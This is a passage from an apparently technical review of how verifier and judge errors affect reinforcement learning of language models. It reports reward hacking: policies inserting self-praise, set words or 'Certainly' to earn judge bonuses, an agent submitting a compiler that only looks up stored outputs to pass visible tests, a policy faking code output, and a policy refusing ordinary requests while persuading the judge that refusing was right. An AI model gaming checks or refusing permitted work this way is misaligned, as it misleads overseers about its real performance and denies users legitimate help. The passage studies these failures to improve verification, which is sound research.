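No people took part in this comparison, and the prompt for judging without a rubric may have affected the result, since it told the judges to rate conciseness and pay special attention to factual errors. Lukassen and colleagues found that recent judges also tend to penalize padding. The preference was weaker on HealthBench prompts. Among those where a majority of the panel picked a winner in both comparisons, the starting model was ahead on 57%. The strong judge did limit the damage. In medicine, overall quality fell by 0.95 points with the strong judge and by 2.26 with the weak one.

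Criteria for what a response should avoid could help, but models may not write good ones. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from their rubrics, the policy's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that a model struggles to predict which mistakes the policy will make.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of criteria at each training step so that the policy doesn't keep optimizing the same rubric. This makes a rubric harder to exploit but doesn't add criteria it lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs rubrics before training starts.

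### Judges with a known bias

An ordinary judge has several biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added one bias at a time in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One judge scored each response with the rubric, and a second added 0.5 if the response had a chosen feature. The bonus was large, since the team counted a response as a success if it scored above 0.5 without the bonus.

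They trained Qwen3-4B with four such features on HealthBench and VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to produce the feature, and the total reward rose while the score without the bonus stalled or fell.

| Dataset | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio early in training | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Good wishes to the user | 1.02 | 68 |
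| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Praise of the response itself | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | A set format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Praise of the response itself | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio is above 1 if the feature was more common in successful responses than in others during the first 60 steps. On both datasets, hacking began sooner when the ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such a feature along with the good responses that contain it, so the policy soon produces it often enough to exploit the bonus. Six runs with one small policy are limited evidence, but the order stayed the same when the researchers changed the size of the bonus. Hacking through self-praise started late, so a few hundred steps without hacking don't prove that a judge is safe.

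Hacking made the policy somewhat less capable. On HealthBench, training without a bonus raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses an LLM judge, the scores of some hacked policies hardly declined, perhaps because that judge also gave higher scores for the same features.

The team also built an agent that looks for hacking by comparing responses from different points in training. Without seeing the bonus, the agent's best version dated the start of the hacking to within 20 steps on average, though it was 82 steps late in one run. Monitors that checked each step separately missed three of the six cases.

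### When the evaluation judge is fooled too

Checking a policy with a stronger judge works only if the policy hasn't learned to fool that judge as well. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate the 0-to-9 scores given by gpt-oss-120b. They then trained policies with the small judges and evaluated those policies with gpt-oss-120b.

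When judges scored answers without reasoning first, policies earned nearly full marks from them in training, but the scores gpt-oss-120b gave those policies eventually fell. This happened with judges of every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, though later with larger ones. Having gpt-oss-120b write a rubric for each prompt raised the trained 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 87.8 to 89.7 (where 100 is perfect), but policies still learned to exploit the judge.

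Judges that had learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its scores did not solve the problem, although policies trained with them scored highly with both those judges and gpt-oss-120b. The researchers read 100 responses from a Llama 3.1 8B policy and found that it was refusing ordinary requests and adding text to persuade the judge that refusing was right. gpt-oss-120b still gave these responses high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times to describe the trick.

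The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy scored 89.6% on Arena-Hard's creative writing tasks, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Every score looked good, and the researchers discovered the failure only by reading the responses. The judges on a panel like the one Mahmoud and colleagues used could share such a weakness.

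## Why verifier errors grow in harder domains

Verifiers also become less reliable as problems get harder, even in mathematics and programming, where an answer is usually either right or wrong. This has several causes, and the simplest applies even when the verifier itself gets no worse.

### Fewer correct answers to reward

Let $a$ be the share of the policy's rollouts that are correct. The verifier rewards a share $1-\text{FNR}$ of those, and a share FPR of the wrong ones. The share of rewarded rollouts that are wrong is therefore

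$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{rewarded}) = \frac{(1-a)\,\text{FPR}}{a\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-a)\,\text{FPR}}$$

The verifier in the earlier example accepts 5% of wrong answers and 90% of correct ones. If the policy solves half of its problems, wrong answers make up 0.025/(0.45 + 0.025), or about 5%, of the answers the verifier accepts. If it solves 2%, they make up 0.049/(0.018 + 0.049), or about 73%.

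| Policy's success rate | Correct rollouts rewarded, per 10,000 | Wrong rollouts rewarded, per 10,000 | Share of rewards that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 5% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 18% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 33% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 51% |
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 73% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 85% |

Youden's J is 0.85 in every row. As the success rate drops below 10%, the number of wrong rollouts that earn a reward hardly changes, but the number of correct ones falls nearly to zero. For wrong answers to earn only a tenth of the rewards at a success rate of 2%, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2%.

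*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same formula for a verifier with no false negatives, and adds that drawing more samples for a hard problem makes it more likely that at least one wrong answer passes. In GRPO with a success rate of 2%, groups of eight and independent errors, the verifier would reward only wrong rollouts in about 29% of groups, and at least one correct rollout in about 14%. The false rewards are also rare within their groups, so they carry large advantages.

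The problem shrinks as the policy gets better at a given task. But under GRPO, the policy learns nothing from tasks it always solves, so training tends to depend on those it can't yet solve reliably.

All of this follows from arithmetic if error rates are the same on easy and hard problems. *Mining or Synthesis?* assumes a fixed false-positive rate because it had no direct measurements of the rate.

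### Mistakes that are harder to catch

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) measured how error rates change with problem difficulty when language models check answers. GPT-4o and 14 open models answered 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text, then judged the answers without seeing a reference. The study measured each problem's difficulty by the average success rate of all 15 models on it.

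On harder problems, the judges accepted a smaller share of the correct answers, so their false-negative rate rose. Their false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted, showed no clear trend. But two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before giving a verdict, both accepted fewer correct answers and caught fewer errors on harder problems.

The false negatives seem to arise partly because judges tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so a judge that gets the problem wrong will reject a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues had another model examine GPT-4o's wrongful rejections on hard problems, and it found a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution in 39.1% of them.

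On questions with only three options, this can make a judge worse than a coin flip. Suppose the right answer is A and the judge always settles on B. It accepts every response of B and rejects the rest. If wrong responses are split evenly between B and C, it accepts none of the correct responses and half of the wrong ones, so J is −0.5.

False positives depended much more on which model had written the answer. Qwen2.5-72B wrongly accepted 32% of the incorrect mathematics solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but 83% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves or make arithmetic errors, while strong models are more likely to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

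As a policy gets stronger during training, a fixed judge may miss a growing share of its mistakes. Test suites have the same weakness, as the programs written by DeepSeek-R1 showed. But a stronger policy also makes fewer mistakes, so there are fewer for the judge to miss. Which effect is larger depends on the run.

Qwen3-32B judged answers to hard mathematics problems about as accurately as Qwen2.5-72B, even though it solved about 60% of the problems itself and Qwen2.5-72B solved about 40%. Both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7, equivalent to a J of 0.4. Gupta and Joshi cite another comparison in which general language models lost about 20 points of accuracy on hard items and the best systems lost 8.

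Most of the judges in these experiments are at least two generations old, and recent models are much better at recognizing correct answers. The judges in the experiments also had no reference answer, whereas judges in RLVR usually do. The results are therefore most relevant to problems without reference answers.

### Longer programs and thinner tests

Rad and colleagues expect test suites to become less complete and less accurate as programming problems get harder, though they don't measure this. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring it. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent has to build a whole program from a written specification. The reference programs range from about 1,500 lines for a parser for the JSON data format to about 110,000 for an operating system kernel.

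The agent can run the visible tests any number of times, and each one checks a single feature. Hidden tests check the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables, group rows and filter results in separate queries, while a hidden test does all three in one query. The specification requires such combinations to work, so a correct program should pass both sets. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the reward-hacking gap.

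Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whatever the size of the task, but the gap grew with size. At the 90th percentile, which reflects the worst runs rather than the typical one, it grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program (28 in the paper's abstract). The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Length is a crude measure of difficulty, though, and accounted for only about a fifth of the variation ($R^2 = 0.21$).

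Part of the trend may come from how the benchmark was built. The shortest tasks have 53 visible tests on average and the longest have 54, although the longest need about nine times as much code. A developer could write more tests for a longer program, but the number of ways features can interact grows faster than the number of features, so testing those interactions would take more and more tests.

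Zhao and colleagues added tests for combinations of features to the visible set. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler task, and barely changed on several others. They suspect that extra tests help when an agent can do the work but has no signal that it needs to, and that some combinations are too hard for the agents.

Despite its name, the gap mostly reflects incomplete work, not deliberate cheating. In the most common failure, the agent built each feature separately, with no shared record of the data the features have to pass to each other. One database built this way passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones.

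The worst case was a C compiler that only looked up stored outputs in a 2,900-line table. The agent had filled the table by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure discarded it because the table scored higher.

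Stronger models had smaller gaps because the gap counts all of a program's hidden failures, and stronger models have fewer of them. This is consistent with the finding that stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch, since the failures that remain can still be the harder ones to find.

Having many tests doesn't help if they all check the same kind of thing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, and it passes all of a standard suite of more than 900 test programs. On the *SpecBench* compiler task, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted when it should have rejected them, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The standard suite contains only valid programs, so it couldn't reveal this fault.

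### What a strong verifier takes

Good tests for very long tasks are possible but take a lot of work. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) built 20 tasks that they estimate would each take a human expert 40 to 400 hours. Most of the verifiers combine several kinds of check, such as running thousands of hidden tests, comparing the new program with an existing one, measuring its speed, and looking for forbidden shortcuts. For some tasks that involve copying a product such as Slack, a second agent also operates the finished program through its interface, and the reward is the lower of the two scores.

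Before accepting a task, the team confirmed that a reference solution passed and that an agent that did nothing failed. They also ran trial attempts, read the logs, and had another agent search for ways to cheat.

The team then collected 1,300 attempts by 13 combinations of model and agent software. In 13.8% of them, the agent took at least one step towards an exploit, and in 10.2% it submitted work containing a clear attempt to bypass the verifier. None of those 132 submissions earned a reward.

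This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the false-positive rate is zero. The audit could find only exploits that left a trace, and Desai and colleagues did not measure how many it missed. It also looked only for cheating, so it would not have counted an incomplete program that passed all the checks without cheating. The 20 tasks, from 11 contributors, are far fewer than a training run needs.

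Many of the tasks were also easier to check than new software would be, because they involved rewriting an existing program in another language, and the old program supplies the expected output for any input. One task checks its result this way with 68,186 comparisons.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that, for coding agents, checking a solution has become harder than producing one. According to the paper, a good verifier must be practical to run at scale, reflect what the user really wants, and withstand a policy trained against it. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to fool, but they cover only a small part of what the user wants. LLM judges cover more but are easier to fool. Expert review does well on both counts but doesn't scale.

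Long programming tasks make verifier errors worse because the specification describes what a program should do but leaves its design open. Different designs fail on different inputs, and nobody can list all those inputs in advance. The Qwen Team therefore built an agent that reads the specification, inspects the finished program and writes tests for it.

They compared this agent's scores with those from each project's original tests, on 104 tasks with up to four candidate programs each. With an early version of its instructions, the agent picked the program that did best on the tests 57.9% of the time. It sometimes repaired a program's bugs before grading it, or excused failed tests. Better instructions raised the figure to 67.4%, but an even more detailed version lowered it to 59.6%. The original tests are incomplete, so some of the disagreements may not be the agent's errors, but a judge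 that disagrees with them about a third of the time is still a noisy source of reward.

The Qwen Team also cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program behaves as intended. But the theorem applies equally to short and long programs, so it doesn't explain why checking gets harder as tasks grow. The experiments with tests and judges are better evidence that it does.

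### When experts and references run out

When problems are hard enough, developers can no longer buy a reliable answer key. Experts make mistakes even when labeling ordinary database questions, and physicians often disagree about whether a response meets a rubric. In research, only a few people may be able to judge an answer.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) describes how nine mathematicians verified the argument and rewrote it for human readers. That much work is reasonable for one important result, but a training run can need verdicts on millions of solutions.

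Screening by a model can reduce the load on experts. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, describes a study of 700 Erdős conjectures that a public database listed as open. An AI system screened attempted solutions and experts evaluated only those that remained, so they would have missed any correct solution that the screening rejected. They counted 13 conjectures as resolved, but for eight of these the system had only found an existing solution in the literature, so the database was wrong to list those eight as open.

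Expert verdicts at this level are not always clear-cut either. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind agent had six solutions "accepted by a majority of assessors" on one set of research problems.

Cheaper substitutes for experts, such as the policy's majority answer, tend to be weakest on hard problems.

Some tasks also look hard only because they are broken. The Qwen Team grouped programming tasks by how often a model solved them. Unclear instructions, or tests that didn't match the instructions, were much more common among the tasks it never solved than among those it usually solved.

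A developer who selects the hardest tasks for training will also collect a disproportionate share of faulty ones, even if hard tasks are no more likely to be faulty when written. Suppose that 5% of tasks are broken, so that no solution can pass, and that the policy also fails every time on 10% of the sound tasks. Out of 1,000 tasks, it never solves 50 broken ones and 95 sound ones. Broken tasks make up 34% of the tasks it never solves, compared with 5% of all tasks.

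### Formal proof and faulty statements

Formal proof helps where experts are scarce, because Lean can check a proof of any difficulty. The reliability of the result still depends on how accurately the problem was translated into a formal statement.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examined five widely used sets of Lean problems, or 13 versions and about 10,000 problems counting modified copies and subsets. Automatic checks raised 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, the checks could also prove that something was wrong, for instance by finding a counterexample to the statement.

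These numbers are not error rates, because many warnings are false alarms and the same fault can appear in several copies of a dataset. Half of the 398 proven faults are the 199 statements that one dataset, ProverBench, declared as axioms. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a model could "prove" such a statement by citing it.

*Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) reports a careful human review of ProofNet, a set of undergraduate mathematics problems, which found mistakes in 118 of the 371 entries (32%). As one check, the reviewers ran an automatic prover and read its proofs to see whether they relied on a flaw in the statement.

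Some faults come from Lean's conventions. For natural numbers, Lean defines both 2 − 3 and 2/0 as 0, so a formula that looks the same as one in a textbook can mean something different. Other faults are ordinary translation mistakes. If a problem is about positive integers but the translation uses natural numbers, the formal statement also covers zero, where the claim may be false.

One problem involved the smallest period of a repeating sequence. The Lean translation required that no smaller number be a period, but the smaller numbers included zero, which Lean's definition always counts as a period. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, which made any conclusion provable.

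Such faults can cause either kind of error. If the translated statement is false, no proof exists and the policy gets no reward, even if it could have solved the original problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements by hand. Two provers had solved none of them before the corrections. Afterwards, one solved three and the other solved two.

If a formal statement is too weak, a trivial proof earns the full reward. For example, an AI system called Aristotle proved a formal version of Erdős Problem 124 that was easier than the question Erdős had meant to ask. Nobody had noticed the difference until Aristotle found a short proof.

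Neither study measured whether faults become more common as the mathematics gets harder, and most of the problems they examined are from contests or undergraduate courses. There is reason to expect that they do, because research problems often use concepts that Lean's library doesn't yet contain, and fewer people can tell whether a translation is right.

Even specialists can miss a subtle weakness in a problem's statement. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, dropped a version of Vaught's conjecture that follows immediately from the continuum hypothesis. This version claims that the number of different countable structures satisfying a given set of axioms is either countable or as large as the set of real numbers. The continuum hypothesis, which mathematicians can neither prove nor disprove from the standard axioms, rules out any size in between.

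Language models can help find faulty translations, but they raise so many false alarms that a person still has to make the final decision. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for several types of error in 92 problems, it found 91% of the labelled errors, but only 24% of its reports were correct.

### Hard problems with cheap checks

A problem can be very hard to solve and still easy to check. Finding the prime factors of a large number may be infeasible, but anyone can multiply the factors to confirm them. Zhou and colleagues give the example of optimization problems in which the solver can supply a certificate proving that no better solution exists, and checking the certificate takes far less work than finding the solution.

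If a check like this has a false-positive rate of zero, it never rewards a wrong answer, even if the policy succeeds only once in a million attempts. The difficulty at such a low base rate is that rewards are rare.

Formal proof can come close to this once the statement is right. In August 2026, OpenAI released results from its Astra model on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that all ten came with proofs that Lean had checked. Someone still has to confirm that each formal statement matches its problem, but that is usually much less work than reading a research proof, and it only has to happen once per problem. Lean can then grade any number of rollouts against the same statement, whereas an expert would have to read each proof separately.

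The claim that checking has become harder than solving therefore fits large programs with open-ended specifications better than it fits mathematics. For developers choosing hard training tasks, the accuracy of the check and the effort it takes are a better guide than the difficulty of the task.

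## What verifier errors do to training

A verifier's error rate describes single verdicts, but a training run adds up the effects of millions of them. If the errors are random, we can calculate their combined effect, which is a useful baseline for the harder case of systematic errors.

### From two error rates to a direction of learning

Rad and colleagues begin with one problem and sort the policy's responses to it into correct and wrong. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy on the problem. As shown earlier, random errors leave an average gap of $J$ between the rewards for correct and wrong responses, and subtracting the group's mean doesn't change this gap.

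GRPO then divides by the standard deviation. The verifier rewards a share $q = \text{FPR} + J\,a$ of all rollouts, so in a large group the standard deviation is $\sigma(a) = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. The average advantages of correct and wrong responses therefore differ by

$$A_{\text{correct}} - A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{J}{\sigma(a)}$$

The next step is to work out how the policy responds. Suppose that one parameter $z$ sets its accuracy, with $a = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to $z$ is $1-a$ for a correct response and $-a$ for a wrong one. GRPO multiplies each gradient by the response's advantage. Correct responses occur with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $1-a$, so the average push on $z$ is

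$$a(1-a)A_{\text{correct}} - (1-a)\,a\,A_{\text{wrong}} = a(1-a)\,\frac{J}{\sigma(a)}$$

A small change in $z$ changes the accuracy by $a(1-a)$ times as much. With step size $\eta$, the accuracy therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(a)}\,\big[a(1-a)\big]^2$$

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- If J is positive, accuracy rises towards 100% (learning).
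- If J is zero, there is no average push, and accuracy moves only by chance (drift).
- If J is negative, accuracy falls towards zero (collapse).

Rad and colleagues summarize the first case as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise slows learning, but with unlimited training the policy would end up the same as it would without noise. The rate is also zero when $a = 0$, so a policy that never solves a problem can't learn to solve it, even from a perfect verifier.

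The derivation assumes that errors are random, updates are small, rollouts always come from the current policy, and training on one problem doesn't affect another. It also includes no penalty for drifting from the starting model. In a fuller version that allows for many ways to be right or wrong, the sign of J still determines the direction, and the correct method that is most common at the start gradually displaces the others.

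### A verifier with J = 0.6

Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 30% of correct ones, so J = 1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.6. If half of the policy's responses are correct, the verifier rewards 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 40% of them. The standard deviation of the rewards is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6} \approx 0.49$, and the advantage gap is 0.6/0.49 ≈ 1.22. A perfect verifier would give a gap of 1/0.5 = 2, so the policy learns at 61% of the normal speed.

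| Policy's accuracy | Advantage gap, perfect verifier | Advantage gap, this verifier | Relative speed of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.59 | 1.78 | 39% |
| 20% | 2.50 | 1.45 | 58% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.22 | 61% |
| 80% | 2.50 | 1.22 | 49% |
| 95% | 4.59 | 1.28 | 28% |

Rad and colleagues' simpler rule is that training takes about 1/J times as long, or 1.67 times in this case. The rule works well in the middle of the table but underestimates the slowdown at both ends, where verifier errors add most of the variation in reward. These errors are mainly false positives when the policy rarely succeeds and false negatives when it nearly always succeeds. The added variation raises the standard deviation, and dividing by it shrinks the advantage of the correct verdicts.

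According to the formula, training with this verifier takes about 1.7 times as many steps as training with a perfect one to raise the model's accuracy from 20% to 80%, and 2.2 times as many to raise it to 95%.

### The test on programming problems

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program against its tests and then flipped the verdict with a fixed probability. Each run lasted 1,410 steps with groups of eight and no drift penalty. They repeated each setting five times.

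| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy on 594 held-out problems | Change from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

As predicted, the policy improved when J was positive, hardly changed when J was zero and collapsed when J was negative. But it collapsed much faster than the formula implies for a J so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing policy writes longer responses, which the training code cuts off and scores as 0. Some of those responses might have been correct, so J may have fallen further during the run.

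The experiment is weaker evidence for "rate, not fate", because all the noisy runs ended below the clean one and 1,410 steps are too few to show whether they would have caught up. Rad and colleagues say they take no position on this.

In the two runs with a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The formula explains this by the difference in standard deviation. At the starting accuracy of about 13%, $\sigma$ is 0.19 for the verifier that makes only false negatives and 0.44 for the one that makes only false positives, so the policy should learn 2.3 times as fast from the first. The two speeds are equal at 50% accuracy, and above that the policy should learn faster from the second. Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives are especially dangerous, but their theory implies this only for problems that the policy usually fails. They cite the speed of learning late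 in training as support, although the theory predicts faster learning at that stage from the verifier that makes only false positives, which would count against their conclusion.

### How much injected noise other runs tolerated

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from MBPP. The reward was the share of three tests that a program passed. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, they randomly chose whether to flip every test result for the whole group of 16 rollouts. The table gives the average reward on 90 held-out problems near the end of training, over three to six runs per setting. The untrained model scored 0.487.

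| Groups flipped | J | Held-out reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.355 |

With up to 20% of groups flipped, the loss was below one point, but the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. A smaller experiment on graduate-level science questions, with one run per setting, also found almost no loss at 30%.

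Flipping the rewards of a whole group is a milder form of noise than flipping those of individual rollouts. It reverses the sign of every advantage but leaves the sizes unchanged, so with flip probability $p$ the average advantage is $1-2p$ times the clean one. If all 16 rollouts in a group are correct, flipping the whole group gives them all a reward of 0, and the group has no effect on training. If only one of the 16 rewards flips, that correct rollout gets a large negative advantage. In the experiments, flipping 10% of individual rollouts lowered Qwen3 8B's best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while flipping 10% of groups lowered it only to 0.891. The first figure comes from only two runs, so its run-to-run variation is uncertain.

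Plesner and colleagues also tried different rates of false positives and false negatives, but this part of the study can't show which kind is worse. For each group, they made one random draw to decide whether to turn all passes into failures and another to decide whether to turn all failures into passes. If only one of these changes happens, every rollout gets the same reward and there is no update. If both happen, the advantages are reversed. Swapping the two rates therefore leaves the distribution of advantages the same, except for a tiny difference caused by a penalty for leaving out the code block. The latest version of the paper therefore qualifies an earlier claim about the importance of precision.

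Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reported similar tolerance in mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO and flipped the rewards for all four rollouts of a question together. With rewards flipped for 40% of questions, the model went from about 5% on MATH-500 to a best score of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without noise.

That result is less impressive than it looks, because the same model did nearly as well when nothing checked its answers. Lv and colleagues rewarded it only for using any of 40 phrases common in reasoning, such as "First I need to", and its score peaked at 70.21% before its responses grew too long to finish. Most of the rise from 5% evidently didn't depend on correct verdicts. The verifier could add about six points beyond that, and 40% noise removed roughly two-thirds of this gain.

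The effect of verifier errors also depends on the starting model. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama 3.1 8B collapsed in the same study when 30% of questions were flipped, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute this to Llama's weaker reasoning before training.

They also trained reward models of different accuracy on pairs of chat responses, where the better response in each pair counted as correct. A policy trained with a 75% accurate model did almost as well as one trained with an 85% accurate model, but one trained with a 65% accurate model did clearly worse. If the models made both kinds of error equally often, accuracies of 65%, 75% and 85% correspond to J values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

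Results differ across studies when J is zero. Rad and colleagues' policy barely moved, while Lv and colleagues' collapsed. Plesner and colleagues' runs ended far apart, with a mean of 0.355 and a standard deviation of 0.339. The theory predicts only that the average push is zero. Individual updates still change the policy, and their effects can accumulate in any direction.

### Why a noisy run can end lower

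One reason is that training may stop before the noisy run catches up. For the earlier verifier with a J of 0.6, the formula estimates that accuracy rises from 20% to about 83% in the time a perfect verifier takes to raise it to 95%. A developer who compares the two runs at that point sees a lower final score for the noisy one.

A *KL penalty* can make the difference permanent. It measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point and pulls it back, with a strength $\beta$ that the developer chooses. Rewards push accuracy up with a force proportional to J, and training settles where the two forces balance. In Rad and colleagues' theory, the final accuracy $a^*$ for a policy that starts at $a_0$ satisfies

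$$\log\frac{a^*}{1-a^*} - \log\frac{a_0}{1-a_0} = \frac{c}{\beta}\cdot\frac{J}{\sigma(a^*)}\,a^*(1-a^*)$$

where $c$ combines the step size and other constants. Suppose that the policy starts at 50% and $c/\beta$ is 10. With a perfect verifier, training settles at about 93%. With the verifier from the example, it settles at about 84%, and more steps don't help. The penalty also has a benefit, since it prevents accuracy from falling all the way to zero when J is negative.

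Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. The study trained for a fixed number of epochs, with a KL penalty and with clipping turned off. Restoring clipping in a short test raised the noisy run's score by about 6 points, so some of the loss came from the training setup.

In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether extra compute could make up for verifier noise. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, with false-positive and false-negative rates from 0 to 50% and with 8, 16 or 32 rollouts per problem. More rollouts helped at every noise level, but noisy runs still did worse overall than clean runs with the same number of rollouts. Each doubling of rollouts added about 3.4 percentage points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

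They present this as evidence against "rate, not fate", but it isn't a direct test. Their runs had a KL penalty, and the theory predicts a lower endpoint with such a penalty. They also increased the number of rollouts rather than the number of steps, because they had found that the training reward leveled off within one pass through the data. In a further test with equal error rates, 64 rollouts at 30% noise beat 4 rollouts with a perfect verifier. The extra rollouts made up for the noise in that comparison, though a developer could have gained more by using them with the perfect verifier.

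Mitsuhashi and colleagues also conclude that false negatives do more harm than false positives, the opposite of Rad and colleagues' result. Their fitted equations give little support for this. For the larger model, the equation predicts that either kind of error alone, at a rate of 30%, would *raise* accuracy by about 8 points. This is hard to believe and may result from the equation's simple form or from having only one run per setting. For the smaller model, 30% false positives lower accuracy by 6.1 points and 30% false negatives lower it by 2.1.

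The standard deviation may explain part of the disagreement. With a perfect verifier, the equations give the smaller model an accuracy of 40 to 53%, depending on the number of rollouts, and the larger model 61 to 68%. Rad and colleagues' formula implies that false positives do more harm when accuracy is below 50%, so they should hurt the smaller model more. With so few runs, though, the match could be due to chance.

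### Systematic errors in an arithmetic task

All of these experiments flipped verdicts at random. Egashira and colleagues compared random flips with errors that have a fixed trigger, using arithmetic problems that a program can check exactly. Each problem was a sum of three to six terms, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with four rollouts per problem. Every problem was new, so neither model could memorize answers. Both models solved about 20% of the problems at the start of training.

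The false-negative triggers included a common way of formatting formulas. The false-positive triggers were an answer close to the correct one and a particular word anywhere in the response. The table gives final accuracy on 500 new problems.

| Verifier's error | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Normal learning |
| Accepts 50% of wrong responses at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
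| Rejects 50% of correct responses at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct responses that contain a displayed formula | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

A *delay* means that accuracy rises more slowly but ends near the clean result. Some runs fit this description only loosely. For example, with half of its correct responses rejected at random, OLMo was still 13.5 points behind at step 500.

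Systematic false negatives only delayed learning, because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so it initially rejected almost all the correct ones. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved normally. OLMo kept writing in English but added repetitive words that confused the language detector. But if a verifier rejects every answer to a certain kind of question, the policy can't learn anything from those questions.

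In a *plateau*, accuracy rises but stops too early. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, the false-positive rate reached nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every rollout then got a reward of 1, so GRPO had almost no reward differences to learn from. In the "Certainly" case, the policy added that word to the start of solutions that were otherwise mostly correct, and training stalled in the same way. For Qwen, even the gain before the plateau is modest, because the untrained model scores 53.3% with less random sampling.

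In a *collapse*, accuracy falls. The policy that earned rewards for "python" began writing code it couldn't run and making up the output. For the sum above, it gave −33.0534 instead of 79.637. These responses earned a reward every time, while honest attempts early in training earned one only about 20% of the time.

The verifier accepted every correct response in this run, so J was 1 − FPR, which can't be negative. Under Rad and colleagues' theory, the policy should have learned, or at worst drifted. The theory fails here because the verifier's errors depended on what the policy wrote as well as on whether the answer was correct.

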